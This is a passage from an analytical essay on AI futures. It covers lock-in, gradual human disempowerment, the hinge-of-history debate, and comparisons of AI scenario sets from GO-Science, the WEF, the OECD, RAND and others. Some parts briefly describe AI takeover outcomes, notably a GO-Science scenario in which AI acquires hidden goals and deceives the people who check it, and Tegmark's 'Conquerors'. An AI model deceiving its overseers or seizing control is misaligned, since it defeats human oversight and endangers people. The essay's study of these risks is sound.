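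Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, and they think it more likely than not that one could last a trillion years, unless it met aliens. These claims are about what AGI would make feasible, and they say much less about whether anyone would do it. One reason to expect lock-in eventually is that even a small risk adds up. If the chance of entering a permanent state were 0.1% each century, the chance over 1,000 centuries would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance per century might instead fall over time, but Finnveden and colleagues reply that if it fell for good, society would already have become more stable in an important way.

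The argument is weakest in assuming that the institution has no serious rivals. A stable regime with strong neighbours could still lose a war, so this kind of lock-in requires either a decisive lead or an agreement among most of the world's powers. It also requires AI that reliably has the intended aims, which nobody yet knows how to build. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to find building it easier, because it could use slow and expensive methods and ban competing AI. If nobody succeeds, they expect misaligned AI to rule rather than politics to continue as usual.

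People could also choose to make fewer arrangements permanent. AI could protect a constitution against coups and forgery while letting voters amend it. Treaties enforced by AI could have expiry dates, which would address MacAskill and Moorhouse's concern that such a treaty might bind two countries long after both regretted it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Lock-in might happen without a conqueror or a founder. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their societies through many ordinary decisions to use AI, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

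Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but more because states and firms need them. Wages make up about 60% of American output and consumer spending about 70%, so most production is by people and for people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate their citizens and extend political rights. States funded by oil depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to what those citizens want. A state that was funded by taxes on AI companies, and used AI as its police and civil service, would need its citizens even less.

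Competition makes relying on AI hard to avoid. A firm that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that limits military AI may fall behind its rivals. Young people also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon replace, so human ability could decline before AI has fully taken over the work.

This could happen without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose people at first receive all of an economy's income, and their income then grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 20%. After 20 years, their income is about 80% higher but makes up less than 5% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities.

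The state could tax AI and share out the proceeds to keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would also make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Letting the state control culture to protect people from manipulative AI would have a similar drawback. Each solution moves the problem to another institution, which faces the same pressure to use AI.

There are good reasons to doubt that people would lose all their rights and influence if AI replaced their work. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, so citizens can keep their rights even when the state has income that doesn't come from their work. Pensioners do little paid work but have great influence in many democracies because they vote. The best reply is that human police, soldiers and judges still enforce the rights of Norwegians and pensioners, and nobody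 has seen what happens to those rights when AI does all the enforcing.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind and points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If AI stopped improving before it could do some essential tasks, the people who did those tasks would keep some bargaining power. They might not have much, though, because wages collapse before full automation in some of Korinek and Suh's simulations.

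Kulveit and colleagues propose slowing the loss of human influence by measuring it, limiting how much power AI accumulates, strengthening human control, and studying how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. Governments could track, for example, AI's share of national output or of major corporate decisions. Such figures would help because there may be no single event for people to react to. But these proposals are research directions more than a plan, and Kulveit and colleagues state that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

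Their evidence that people would lose influence is better than their evidence that the loss would be permanent. An electorate that still controlled the army could take power back from AI-run firms, however rich those firms were. For the loss to be permanent, several institutions would have to fail together, and AI would probably have to control the use of force.

### The hinge of history

If any of these processes happened soon, people alive today would have an extraordinary influence on the future. In *On What Matters* (2011), the British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people acted wisely in the next few centuries, and that their descendants could then spread through the galaxy.

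In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2022) argues that Parfit was probably wrong. He wants to know whether altruists should spend their money now or save it for a more important time, so he measures a period's influence by how much good a given amount of resources is expected to do if spent directly then rather than invested. One of his arguments is that there may be a trillion trillion people to come, in which case the chance of being among the million most influential, before looking at any evidence, would be one in a million trillion.

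Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must be to overcome a low starting probability, or prior. Suppose that humanity will last 10,000 centuries, each equally likely to be the most influential, so that the prior for this one is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the evidence, such as nuclear weapons and rapid progress in AI, is 1,000 times likelier to appear in the most influential century than in any other. The probability that this is the most influential century is then

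(1 × 1,000) ÷ (1 × 1,000 + 9,999 × 1) = 1,000 ÷ 10,999 ≈ 9.1%

The evidence has in effect reduced the candidates from 10,000 centuries to 11, a factor of roughly 1,000, which is large but not absurd. If output grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^86, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth at today's pace can therefore last for only a small part of a long history. But a century of fast growth need not be a very influential one.

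The prior matters as much as the evidence. With the same factor of 1,000, the answer ranges from almost certain to almost impossible.

| Prior that this century is the most influential | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill's prior assumes a vast future population. Parfit called this period dangerous because humanity might not survive it, but if people knew that trillions of descendants would follow them, they would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

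Allowing for an early end changes the prior enormously. Let N be the number of centuries left, including this one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that N is 1 and a 90% chance that it is 10,000. The expected value of N is about 9,000, and dividing 1 by that gives a prior of about 0.01%. Mogensen shows that this is the wrong calculation. The prior should be the expected value of 1/N:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.1

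The prior is therefore about 10%, roughly 900 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that this century is the last, which would make it the most influential one left. If humanity lasts 10,000 centuries, the prior is still 1 in 10,000. But early lock-in would affect this calculation much as early extinction does, since later centuries would have little left to decide. A prior of 1 in 10,000 is therefore too low for anyone who gives lock-in this century a 10% chance.

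MacAskill also argues that educated Europeans in 1600 had little chance of improving the distant future, because they knew too little science and held too many moral views that now seem badly wrong. If growing knowledge has kept raising people's influence over the future, later generations should have more influence than the present one. Mogensen replies that MacAskill mostly compares the present with earlier times and says little about whether influence rose steadily during those earlier times.

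He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count lasting changes in values as direct spending. If investment meant giving up an immediate benefit for one in the distant future, everything done to shape that future would be investment, and the question of whether to spend now would not arise.

Mogensen's replies weaken the case against the hinge of history hypothesis, but they don't show that Parfit was right. Many decisions can be made without comparing this century with every future one. For example, a government considering an army run by AI needs to know whether it could reverse the decision, not whether people in the year 5000 will face a more important one.

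### Which decisions can wait

In later work on that more practical question, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people need to prepare for more than aligning superintelligence with their aims, because some decisions will have to be made before superintelligence can help. They reject the view that everything depends on alignment. People who hold that view expect a misaligned superintelligence to take over and an aligned one to solve all the other problems.

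They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The cost of running an AI of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run AI has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continue until AI matches human researchers, AI research effort will then grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research. In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold. Even in their conservative projection, it grows fivefold a year, or almost ten million-fold in ten years.

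MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by raising the requirement from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. This margin is a guess, and Jones's work on weak links suggests it could be far too small if some experiments are essential and cannot go faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that average progress could still be very fast if mathematics and computing advanced quickly while medicine stood still. This is true of the average, but patients waiting for a cure would benefit little from it.

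One thought experiment illustrates what such a pace would mean for decision-makers by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a one-day deadline would have led to a much riskier choice. AI advisers could help, but elections, treaty talks and human learning would not become ten times faster.

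MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare now for only some problems. They choose these by asking whether a problem will come before AI can help with it, and whether the chance to deal with it will disappear before then.

| Decision | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on any one group taking power | Now | Agreement gets harder once the likely winners are known |
| Rules for autonomous weapons and outer space | Now | Early rules can last for decades |
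| Who holds high office when superintelligence arrives | Years ahead | Terms and appointments last for years |
| Letting officials use advanced AI | Now | Changing security and purchasing rules takes time |
| Settling other star systems | Postpone by agreement | Later people could use much better advice |
| Most work on nanotechnology | Later | It will probably arrive late, so a few experts are enough for now |
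| Searching for new drugs by hand | Later | AI may soon do it much faster |

The United States and China could both gain from a deal to share power, but they would have to make it before either side had won. Suppose that each side values power by its square root, so that each additional share is worth less than the one before, and that the weaker side has a 20% chance of getting all the world's power and the stronger side an 80% chance. A guaranteed 20% of that power would be worth √0.2, or about 0.45, to the weaker side, while its gamble would be worth only 0.2. For the stronger side, a guaranteed 80% would be worth about 0.89 and the gamble 0.8. Once one side had won, it would lose its reason to share, so the promise would have to be binding in advance, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit would be very hard to arrange.

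Acting early is also risky, because rules written by people who know little about advanced AI could become permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that some restrictions could be temporary or start only under agreed conditions. For instance, limits on claiming resources in space might apply only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Leaving a decision to better-informed people can also require action now. Countries that want their descendants to decide how to settle other stars would need an agreement to hold back in place before any of them could launch the first probe.

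## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

Rules made before anyone knows how AI will develop have to work in very different futures, so planners test them against a small set of contrasting scenarios. To build the set, they choose a question and a date, then list the factors that could affect the answer. From these they pick out the critical uncertainties, the important factors whose course nobody knows. They then combine the possible outcomes of these uncertainties, discard the combinations that cannot occur, and write a story for each one they keep.

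Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many radiologists it will need in 2040, because training one takes more than ten years. The age of the population matters, but everyone who will be 70 in 2040 is already in their fifties, so ageing goes into every scenario as one of Wack's predetermined elements. The ministry is much less sure how reliably AI will read scans and whether the law will let it do so without a doctor. Combining two possible outcomes for each uncertainty gives four scenarios.

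Unreliable AI could be allowed to work alone. Hospitals used Epic's unreliable sepsis tool, and a country short of doctors might accept a poor scan reader too. The ministry might discard this scenario on the assumption that no government would allow it, and would then have no plan if it happened.

### Two axes and four futures for jobs

The simplest version of the method uses two critical uncertainties with two outcomes each. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) applies it to work in 2030. One uncertainty is how fast AI advances, and the other is how many workers have the skills to use it.

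| Scenario | AI advance | Workforce readiness | Work in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Widespread | Many occupations disappear, but new ones grow fast as people direct groups of AI agents |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | Limited | Firms automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment spikes |
| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental | Widespread | People work alongside AI, and most industries change gradually |
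| Stalled Progress | Incremental | Limited | Firms automate to make up for scarce skills, and only a few places benefit |

Managers can easily remember four scenarios, and arranging them in a grid lets managers compare two futures that differ in one respect. Supercharged Progress and The Age of Displacement should differ only in workforce readiness, so comparing them should show what better training would achieve.

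Supercharged Progress and The Age of Displacement also differ in who controls AI. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI cheap. In The Age of Displacement, a handful of companies as powerful as states control the leading models, the computing power and the data. A reader can't tell how much of the unemployment comes from poor worker training and how much from concentrated ownership. Control of AI is a third uncertainty, which the World Economic Forum included in the scenarios without giving it an axis. Investment is another, since a collapse in the value of AI companies comes before both scenarios of incremental AI progress.

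The two axes also depend on each other. Workers are ready for AI only in relation to what it can do, and skills that suit the Co-Pilot Economy might be obsolete in a world of exponential progress. Supercharged Progress therefore assumes a radical redesign of education and training to make readiness widespread. A child who started secondary school in 2026 will probably still be there in 2030, which leaves little time for the redesign to take effect. The two-axis method requires a scenario for every corner of the grid, even though this one may be nearly impossible.

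Adding a third axis for ownership would give eight futures, and each further axis would double the number. Beyond three or four axes, planners need a systematic way to discard most of the combinations.

### From 32 combinations to five

Morphological analysis means listing the possible states of several factors, forming every combination, and removing the inconsistent ones. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined this method with expert workshops in 2023. Its report *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how staff and more than 70 experts identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five broader ones: how capable AI is, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations.

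Judging 32 worlds is hard because each combines five outcomes that must be considered together. The team instead checked whether each outcome could occur alongside each outcome of the other four uncertainties, which makes 40 pairs. This is efficient because one impossible pair rules out every world that contains it. For example, if highly capable AI could never be open to everyone, 8 of the 32 worlds would be ruled out.

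The team removed combinations it considered "particularly implausible or incoherent", which left 13. Experts then voted for the ones that would make the most diverse and interesting set, and GO-Science developed five. There are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13, so the vote shaped the final set at least as much as removing the implausible and incoherent combinations did.

GO-Science published tables of the pairings that experts found most coherent for capability, access, safety and use, without calling any pair impossible. The experts thought that high capability fits best with controlled access, because the best models need so much money and computing power. Even so, one of the five final scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, has the highest score for both capability and openness. GO-Science was right to keep this unlikely pair, because a company could choose to publish its best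 model, or someone could steal the model and publish it.

The tables also show that testing pairs is not enough and that somebody still has to judge each world as a whole. The experts judged that high capability fits with controlled access, controlled access fits with high international cooperation, and high capability fits with low cooperation. Each claim is reasonable, but no world can satisfy all three. If a few companies control very capable AI, countries either cooperate closely or they don't, and one of the claims fails either way.

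### What GO-Science changed in 2026

After three years of progress in AI, GO-Science revised its first set of scenarios. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, keeps four of the old scenarios in altered form and adds a new one. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
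| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The sixth uncertainty, job displacement, used to be part of adoption. Separating the two made room for a new scenario, Augmented Growth, in which about half of businesses have adopted AI but overall unemployment stays stable. The 2023 team could not easily have described this world because, when they grouped their 27 uncertainties, they put AI use and its effects on a single axis. That grouping obscured the scenario before the team began discarding combinations.

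GO-Science also found a combination that should not have passed the first test. AI Disrupts the Workforce, one of the 2023 scenarios, assumed only moderate use of AI, a score of 3. But AI can't displace many workers unless many firms adopt it, so the updated version, Transformation Economy, scores 5 for use.

The scores are less exact than they look. They are relative to what seemed plausible in mid-2026 for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026. Slow Burn has an access score of 3 in its own story and 2 in the annex that lists the changes. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 15,625 combinations (5⁶), and people could easily differ by a point on any score.

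### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. It dropped public backlash, for example, because backlash matters mainly by making other factors more likely, such as an international treaty. It also dropped job losses, because they mostly follow from how capable AI is.

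Each of the nine became a question with a yes-or-no answer:

- Can AI agents reliably do ordinary office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to align AI that is too advanced for people to check?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
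- Is any single developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- Can anyone download a very large model?
- Have both the American and Chinese governments launched huge projects to win an AI race?
- Do at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI?

Yes-or-no answers are crude, because a speed-up of 2.9 times counts the same as none. But they make the combinations easy to count. Nine questions give 512 (2⁹) possible worlds, and the team described four rules for eliminating some of them. Publishing the rules lets outsiders check whether the excluded worlds are impossible.

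| Excluded combination | The team's reason | Is it impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not speed up research threefold, and nobody can align very advanced AI | Alignment matters less if AI is weaker | No, it described the world when the team finished in April 2025 |
| One developer is a year ahead, the American lead over China is narrow, and there is no treaty | The two leads contradict each other | Only if the front-runner is American |
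| Anyone can download a very large model, and no large-scale misuse follows | Misuse matters more for policy | No, and the team does not call it unlikely |
| The United States and China race, but AI does not speed up research threefold | Governments would not treat AI as a security priority | No |

The last rule excludes what the Centre for Future Generations calls "unrealistic AI arms race dynamics". But by the Centre's definition, a race begins when both governments launch large projects to gain a decisive advantage. They could do that because they expect AI to speed up research, or just because they fear that the other side will gain the advantage first. The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942, three years before anyone had an atomic bomb, partly because it feared a German one. A race is therefore possible without automated research, and the two sides might do well to negotiate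 during such a race, since neither would yet have much to lose.

The rule about leads looks more like logic, but it holds only if the front-runner is American. An American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of every Chinese company, so the American lead can't be narrow. If the front-runner is Chinese, the best American developer is behind, and so less than a year ahead. Read literally, the rule therefore excludes scenarios in which China has a clear lead and no treaty exists, which an American or European government would very much want to consider. The team also explains the rule with a different definition, in which the United States is at least a year ahead of China. Under that definition, the two leads are compatible.

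Only the third rule is explicitly about relevance. The team left out harmless open models to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it thought policymakers would learn more from harmful ones. A government deciding whether to ban the release of large models would therefore see the downsides of allowing release more clearly than the downsides of a ban.

Taken literally, the four rules leave 210 of the 512 worlds. AI speeds up research threefold in half of the original worlds, and the rules keep 168 of those 256. They keep only 42 of the other 256, because two of the rules apply only to that half. The share of worlds with slower progress therefore falls from a half to a fifth before anyone has written a story. Alignment is solved in all 42 remaining slower worlds, because the first rule removed those where it is not.

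The team sorted the remaining worlds into about ten groups, drafted a story for each, and asked 20 outside experts to criticise the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some of the experts thought that rival powers might instead stay armed and cautious for years, so the team wrote both endings.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff), with two endings each. It guides readers through them using only two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate. The other factors still affect the stories, but most readers will remember the set as another two-axis grid.

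### One dimension, or an outcome as an axis

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which the OECD offers as a baseline for analysing AI's future effects, bases its scenarios on how capable AI will become and almost entirely avoids combinations. In the four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper gives possible causes for each, along with the evidence for and against it. It compares a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag made faster flight impractical.

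Hobbs and colleagues divide AI capability into nine abilities, including language, creativity, social interaction and handling objects, and rate each from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress slows, language reaches 4 by 2030, while handling objects stays at 2. Separate ratings show uneven capability far better than GO-Science's single score. The main paths assume that the nine abilities keep improving at their present relative rates, so each path also has two variants in which some ability gets ahead or falls behind. In one, AI becomes very good at digital work but never learns to act well in the physical world.

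Concrete estimates make these paths easier to check than most scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues estimated that if progress stalled soon after 2025, AI in mid-2030 would succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert four hours. METR's figure for the same measure in November 2026 is up to 27 hours. The two sets of tasks differ, but that difference can't easily explain an almost sevenfold gap, so the stall they described has not happened. AI progress could still stall in 2027, but at a much higher level, and a government that still uses this scenario should raise the level of AI capability it starts from.

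Varying only the speed of progress keeps the set of scenarios clear, but leaves out what people do with AI. Two countries could both have accelerating progress, one with most of its citizens out of work and the other with a four-day week. Hobbs and colleagues treat investment, regulation and public opinion mainly as influences on the speed of progress, so anyone planning for schools or the army has to add these social outcomes to the scenarios.

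*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), starts where the OECD paper ends, by assuming that AGI is possible and will transform the world. It describes how AGI might affect the balance of power, using a grid that combines two levels of centralisation with four outcomes.

| Who gains | Several actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
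|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its rivals | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues chose these futures because their effects would be enormous, even if some are unlikely, and revised them after interviewing 26 researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They do not claim to cover every possibility. Selecting for impact makes sense when a rare event could be catastrophic, just as a town beside a river plans for a once-a-century flood.

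But who gains is an outcome, so using it as an axis limits what the grid can show. Pavel and colleagues want the scenarios to demonstrate that centralisation is "a crucial determinant" of geopolitical outcomes. In their grid, however, every outcome occurs both with and without centralisation, so the United States can win or lose either way. Any reason to think that centralisation helps one side therefore has to come from the stories.

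### How each set treats AI that overtakes people

The scenario sets differ most in whether AI surpasses people within the period they cover. Some end just before this transition, while others start with it.

| Set | How far AI gets |
|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Up to a sharp acceleration towards AGI by 2030 |
| GO-Science, first set | Up to an early form of AGI by 2030, with superintelligence as a separate shock |
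| GO-Science, 2026 | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks in two scenarios, level with most people at most tasks in two, and better than experts at virtually all in one |
| Centre for Future Generations | From useful but narrow tools in Plateau to superintelligence in Takeoff |
| Hobbs and colleagues | From the level of 2025 to AGI and superintelligence, as two variants of the fastest path |
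| Pavel and colleagues | AGI is possible by assumption, though two scenarios halt its development |

GO-Science covers AI that outperforms experts in a single scenario, Take-Off. In this scenario, AI automates AI research and compresses decades of science into years. It also acquires hidden goals in training and deceives the people who check it. Meanwhile, the United States and China race each other, and unemployment rises above recession levels. Any of these could happen without the others. A department that tests a policy only against Take-Off could not tell whether the policy failed because AI was so capable, because it was misaligned, or because countries were hostile.

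The first UK set offered a better contrast at the highest level of capability, with one scenario that had a safety score of 1 and another, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, that had a 4. GO-Science merged the two in 2026 because they overlapped, and gave the merged scenario a safety score of 1. No scenario in the new set describes AI that surpasses experts and does what its makers want, although such AI could still concentrate power or put people out of work.

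Hobbs and colleagues distinguish AGI from superintelligence, which helps readers who think the first could arrive long before the second. The World Economic Forum's scenarios are of little use for studying that interval, because even the fastest one ends before AGI arrives. They are reasonable for a company planning whom to hire by 2030, but would be a poor basis for deciding who should control a superintelligence.

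### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

GO-Science does not assess how likely its scenarios are, and argues that calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty. Hobbs and colleagues also decline to give probabilities. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions, and the evidence was too weak to discount any of the four paths. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods but left them out because it wanted readers to think about each possibility on its merits.

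The amount of detail in a scenario is another good reason not to give it a single probability. Suppose that each of the six scores in Take-Off has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all six are right is 0.5⁶, or under 2%. The story also predicts that the American government will partner with its AI companies and that young people will prefer AI companions to friends, which lowers the chance further. A minister who saw "2%" might ignore the scenario, even though its central event, AI that outperforms experts, had a 50% chance.

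Probabilities would also be hard to interpret. The UK scenarios overlap, and the world could move from one to another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. The scenarios assume the UK government does nothing new about AI, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. In 2025, GO-Science itself called this assumption implausible.

Scenarios without numerical probabilities still involve judgements of likelihood, because calling a scenario plausible implies that its chance is not negligible. In its first set, GO-Science described superintelligence by 2030 as "possible, but not likely", and so treated it as a "wildcard", a shock for testing plans, instead of giving it a scenario. In 2026, GO-Science made AI that outperforms experts at virtually everything, a slightly lower bar, one of its five main scenarios. It had evidently come to take such AI more seriously, but without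 a number nobody can tell by how much, or check later whether the first judgement was a mistake.

Readers will also assign their own probabilities to the scenarios. Of GO-Science's five 2026 scenarios, two have slow progress, two have continued progress and one has a take-off. A reader who treats all five as equally likely assumes a 40% chance of a slowdown only because GO-Science included two slow-progress scenarios.

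It would be more useful to give probabilities for single factors, not for whole stories. Erdil, for example, estimates about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces better-than-expert AI before 2029. People can compare this forecast with others and score it when the date arrives. Planners could put it beside Take-Off as a rough guide to one part of the story, without estimating the chance of the whole.

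### The combinations that nobody wrote about

The method requires judgement at every step. A team must decide which factors to list, how to group them, what counts as a "yes", which pairs cannot occur and which of the remaining scenarios are interesting. The method makes these decisions easier to see, but two competent teams could follow the same steps and produce very different sets. GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations both used morphological analysis to study AI at roughly the same time. The current UK set has a separate axis for job displacement, while the Centre dropped it because it considered it merely a consequence.

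This matters most when the combination that occurs is one the scenarios left out. GO-Science admits that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to wider adoption, and that law, culture or lack of access could keep adoption low even if capability is high. None of its five scenarios has that combination. It is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and software development in 2026 already showed a mild version of it, with coding activity rising much faster than releases. A ministry that relied on the five scenarios might prepare for mass unemployment or for slow progress, but have no plan for highly capable AI that most hospitals and schools hardly use.

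More scenarios would not solve this, because people can't keep 210 worlds in mind. Planners can do better by keeping a list of the combinations they discarded, with the reason for each, and showing it to people who disagree with them. They need to review the list whenever AI does something they thought was years away. It also helps to separate the self-contradictory worlds from those that only seemed unlikely or uninteresting. For the second group, planners could use Pavel and colleagues' test and ask which worlds would do the most damage if they happened. A world in which China has a clear lead and there is no treaty, which one line of the Centre's rules removed, would probably rank near the top.

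## Scenarios for the long-run future of humanity

Over several centuries, most of the factors on a planner's list stop mattering, and new ones appear that nobody could have named. Whether China leads the United States in AI matters a great deal for 2030, but both countries may be gone by 2500. Advisers to a European king in 1526 might have listed the Ottoman advance, the Reformation and the price of pepper as their critical uncertainties. All of these mattered at the time, but no combination of them would have suggested steam engines or antibiotics.

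People who study the long-run future first sort futures into broad end states, such as extinction, or long trajectories, such as repeated rise and collapse, and then consider what might lead to them. This leaves out almost all detail, but it can make prediction easier. As Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity*, it may be hard to guess where a traveller will be an hour after setting out, but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five hours.

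### Sorting by technology

Bostrom sorts futures by how far technology develops and whether it stays at that level. His four scenarios are human extinction; recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers; a plateau, in which technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level; and posthumanity, in which the human condition changes radically. A society counts as posthuman if it has at least one of several features, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or almost no psychological suffering.

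Bostrom doubts that recurrent collapse could go on indefinitely. Its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. If each cycle had a 10% chance of ending in extinction or a breakthrough to posthumanity, the chance of the pattern surviving 50 cycles would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If the 10% halved with every cycle, the pattern would have about an 81% chance of never ending, but the continuing decline would need an explanation.

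He also thinks a permanent plateau is unlikely. The laws of physics seem to permit a posthuman condition, and if getting there takes a long series of feasible steps, people only need enough time. They could decide to stop, but the decision would have to hold in every country for tens of thousands of years. The surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might change human life enough to count as posthuman. This is a good argument against a permanent plateau, but a much weaker one against a plateau of 500 years, which would cover the lives of everyone now alive and their great-grandchildren.

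*Long-term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, a 2019 paper by Seth Baum and colleagues, uses similar classes. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directed, lists them as status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical trajectories. In an astronomical trajectory, civilisation spreads beyond Earth. A separate class for this distinguishes how advanced a civilisation is from how large it becomes, since Bostrom's posthumans might never leave their planet.

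### Sorting by beliefs and values

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, first looked for the one correct forecast. After giving up on that, he collected statements about the future from corporate plans, laws, science fiction, opinion polls and the last chapters of books. Nearly all of them fell into four groups (Dator, 2009, *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*). Continued Growth is the official view of almost every government. Collapse can come from war, disease or a ruined environment. In Discipline, people give up endless growth and organise life around values such as religion or love of the land. In Transformation, technologies such as AI and genetic engineering turn humanity into something new.

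Dator uses the piles in workshops, where each group receives one future and must accept it as the world its members live in. They work out what people do all day and which of today's worries have disappeared, then discuss how likely and desirable that future is. In August 2006, organisers in Hawaii led more than 500 residents into four rooms, each furnished as a different version of the islands in 2050. Participants spent 45 minutes in each of two futures. The purpose is to weaken the common assumption that the future will be an intensified version of the present.

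Dator insists that none of the four futures is good or bad in itself, and that all are equally probable in the long run. This is a sensible rule for workshops because it stops people from dismissing the future they dislike, but it has little support as a forecast, since the categories reflect what people imagine and not how often it happens. Dator also tells participants that they can always find a way to live successfully in whatever comes, which can't be true of human extinction, a possibility his Collapse category includes.

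The Global Scenario Group, which the Stockholm Environment Institute convened in 1995, sorted futures by their values and institutions. In Conventional Worlds, present patterns continue, steered either by markets or by reforming governments. In Barbarization, crises lead to authoritarian rule (Fortress World) or to general collapse (Breakdown). In a Great Transition, people build a different kind of society, either as small self-sufficient communities or as a renewed global civilisation. *Great Transition*, by Raskin, Banuri and colleagues, describes this as a future of "enriched lives, human solidarity and environmental sustainability", and admits that it may be improbable.

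This scheme includes judgments about which futures are desirable. In the Great Transition Initiative's *Which Future Are We Living In?*, a retrospective on the work, Paul Raskin calls every version of Conventional Worlds highly problematic. Someone who expects markets and new technology to deal with climate change would therefore find their preferred future classed as problematic.

In *Excluded futures*, Raskin and Swart (2020) find that official climate and biodiversity assessments rarely consider futures outside Conventional Worlds. They attribute this "continuity bias" partly to models fitted to trends that unfolded gradually. They also believe that all of their futures already exist in the world today, in proportions that vary from place to place.

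### Twelve outcomes after superintelligence

In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible outcomes of the attempt to build superintelligence. They differ mainly in who holds power and what happens to people. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each outcome in a line or two.

| Who holds power | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence, with people still alive | **Benevolent Dictator** rules openly and most people approve; **Protector God** helps from hiding; **Gatekeeper** only prevents a rival superintelligence; **Zookeeper** keeps a few unhappy people |
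| People who control a superintelligence | **Enslaved God** produces enormous wealth, for good or bad ends |
| No single ruler | **Libertarian Utopia** relies on property rights; **Egalitarian Utopia** abolishes property and guarantees an income |
| AI that replaces people | **Conquerors** get rid of humanity; **Descendants** take over so gracefully that people are proud of them |
| Nobody, or people without superintelligence | **1984** is a surveillance state that bans the research; **Reversion** is a return to life without modern technology; **Self-destruction** is extinction by other means |

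Tegmark asked readers to vote online for the outcome they preferred, as he discussed with IEEE Spectrum. Such a vote can show what people want, but not how likely each outcome is.

### One benevolent AI in five schemes

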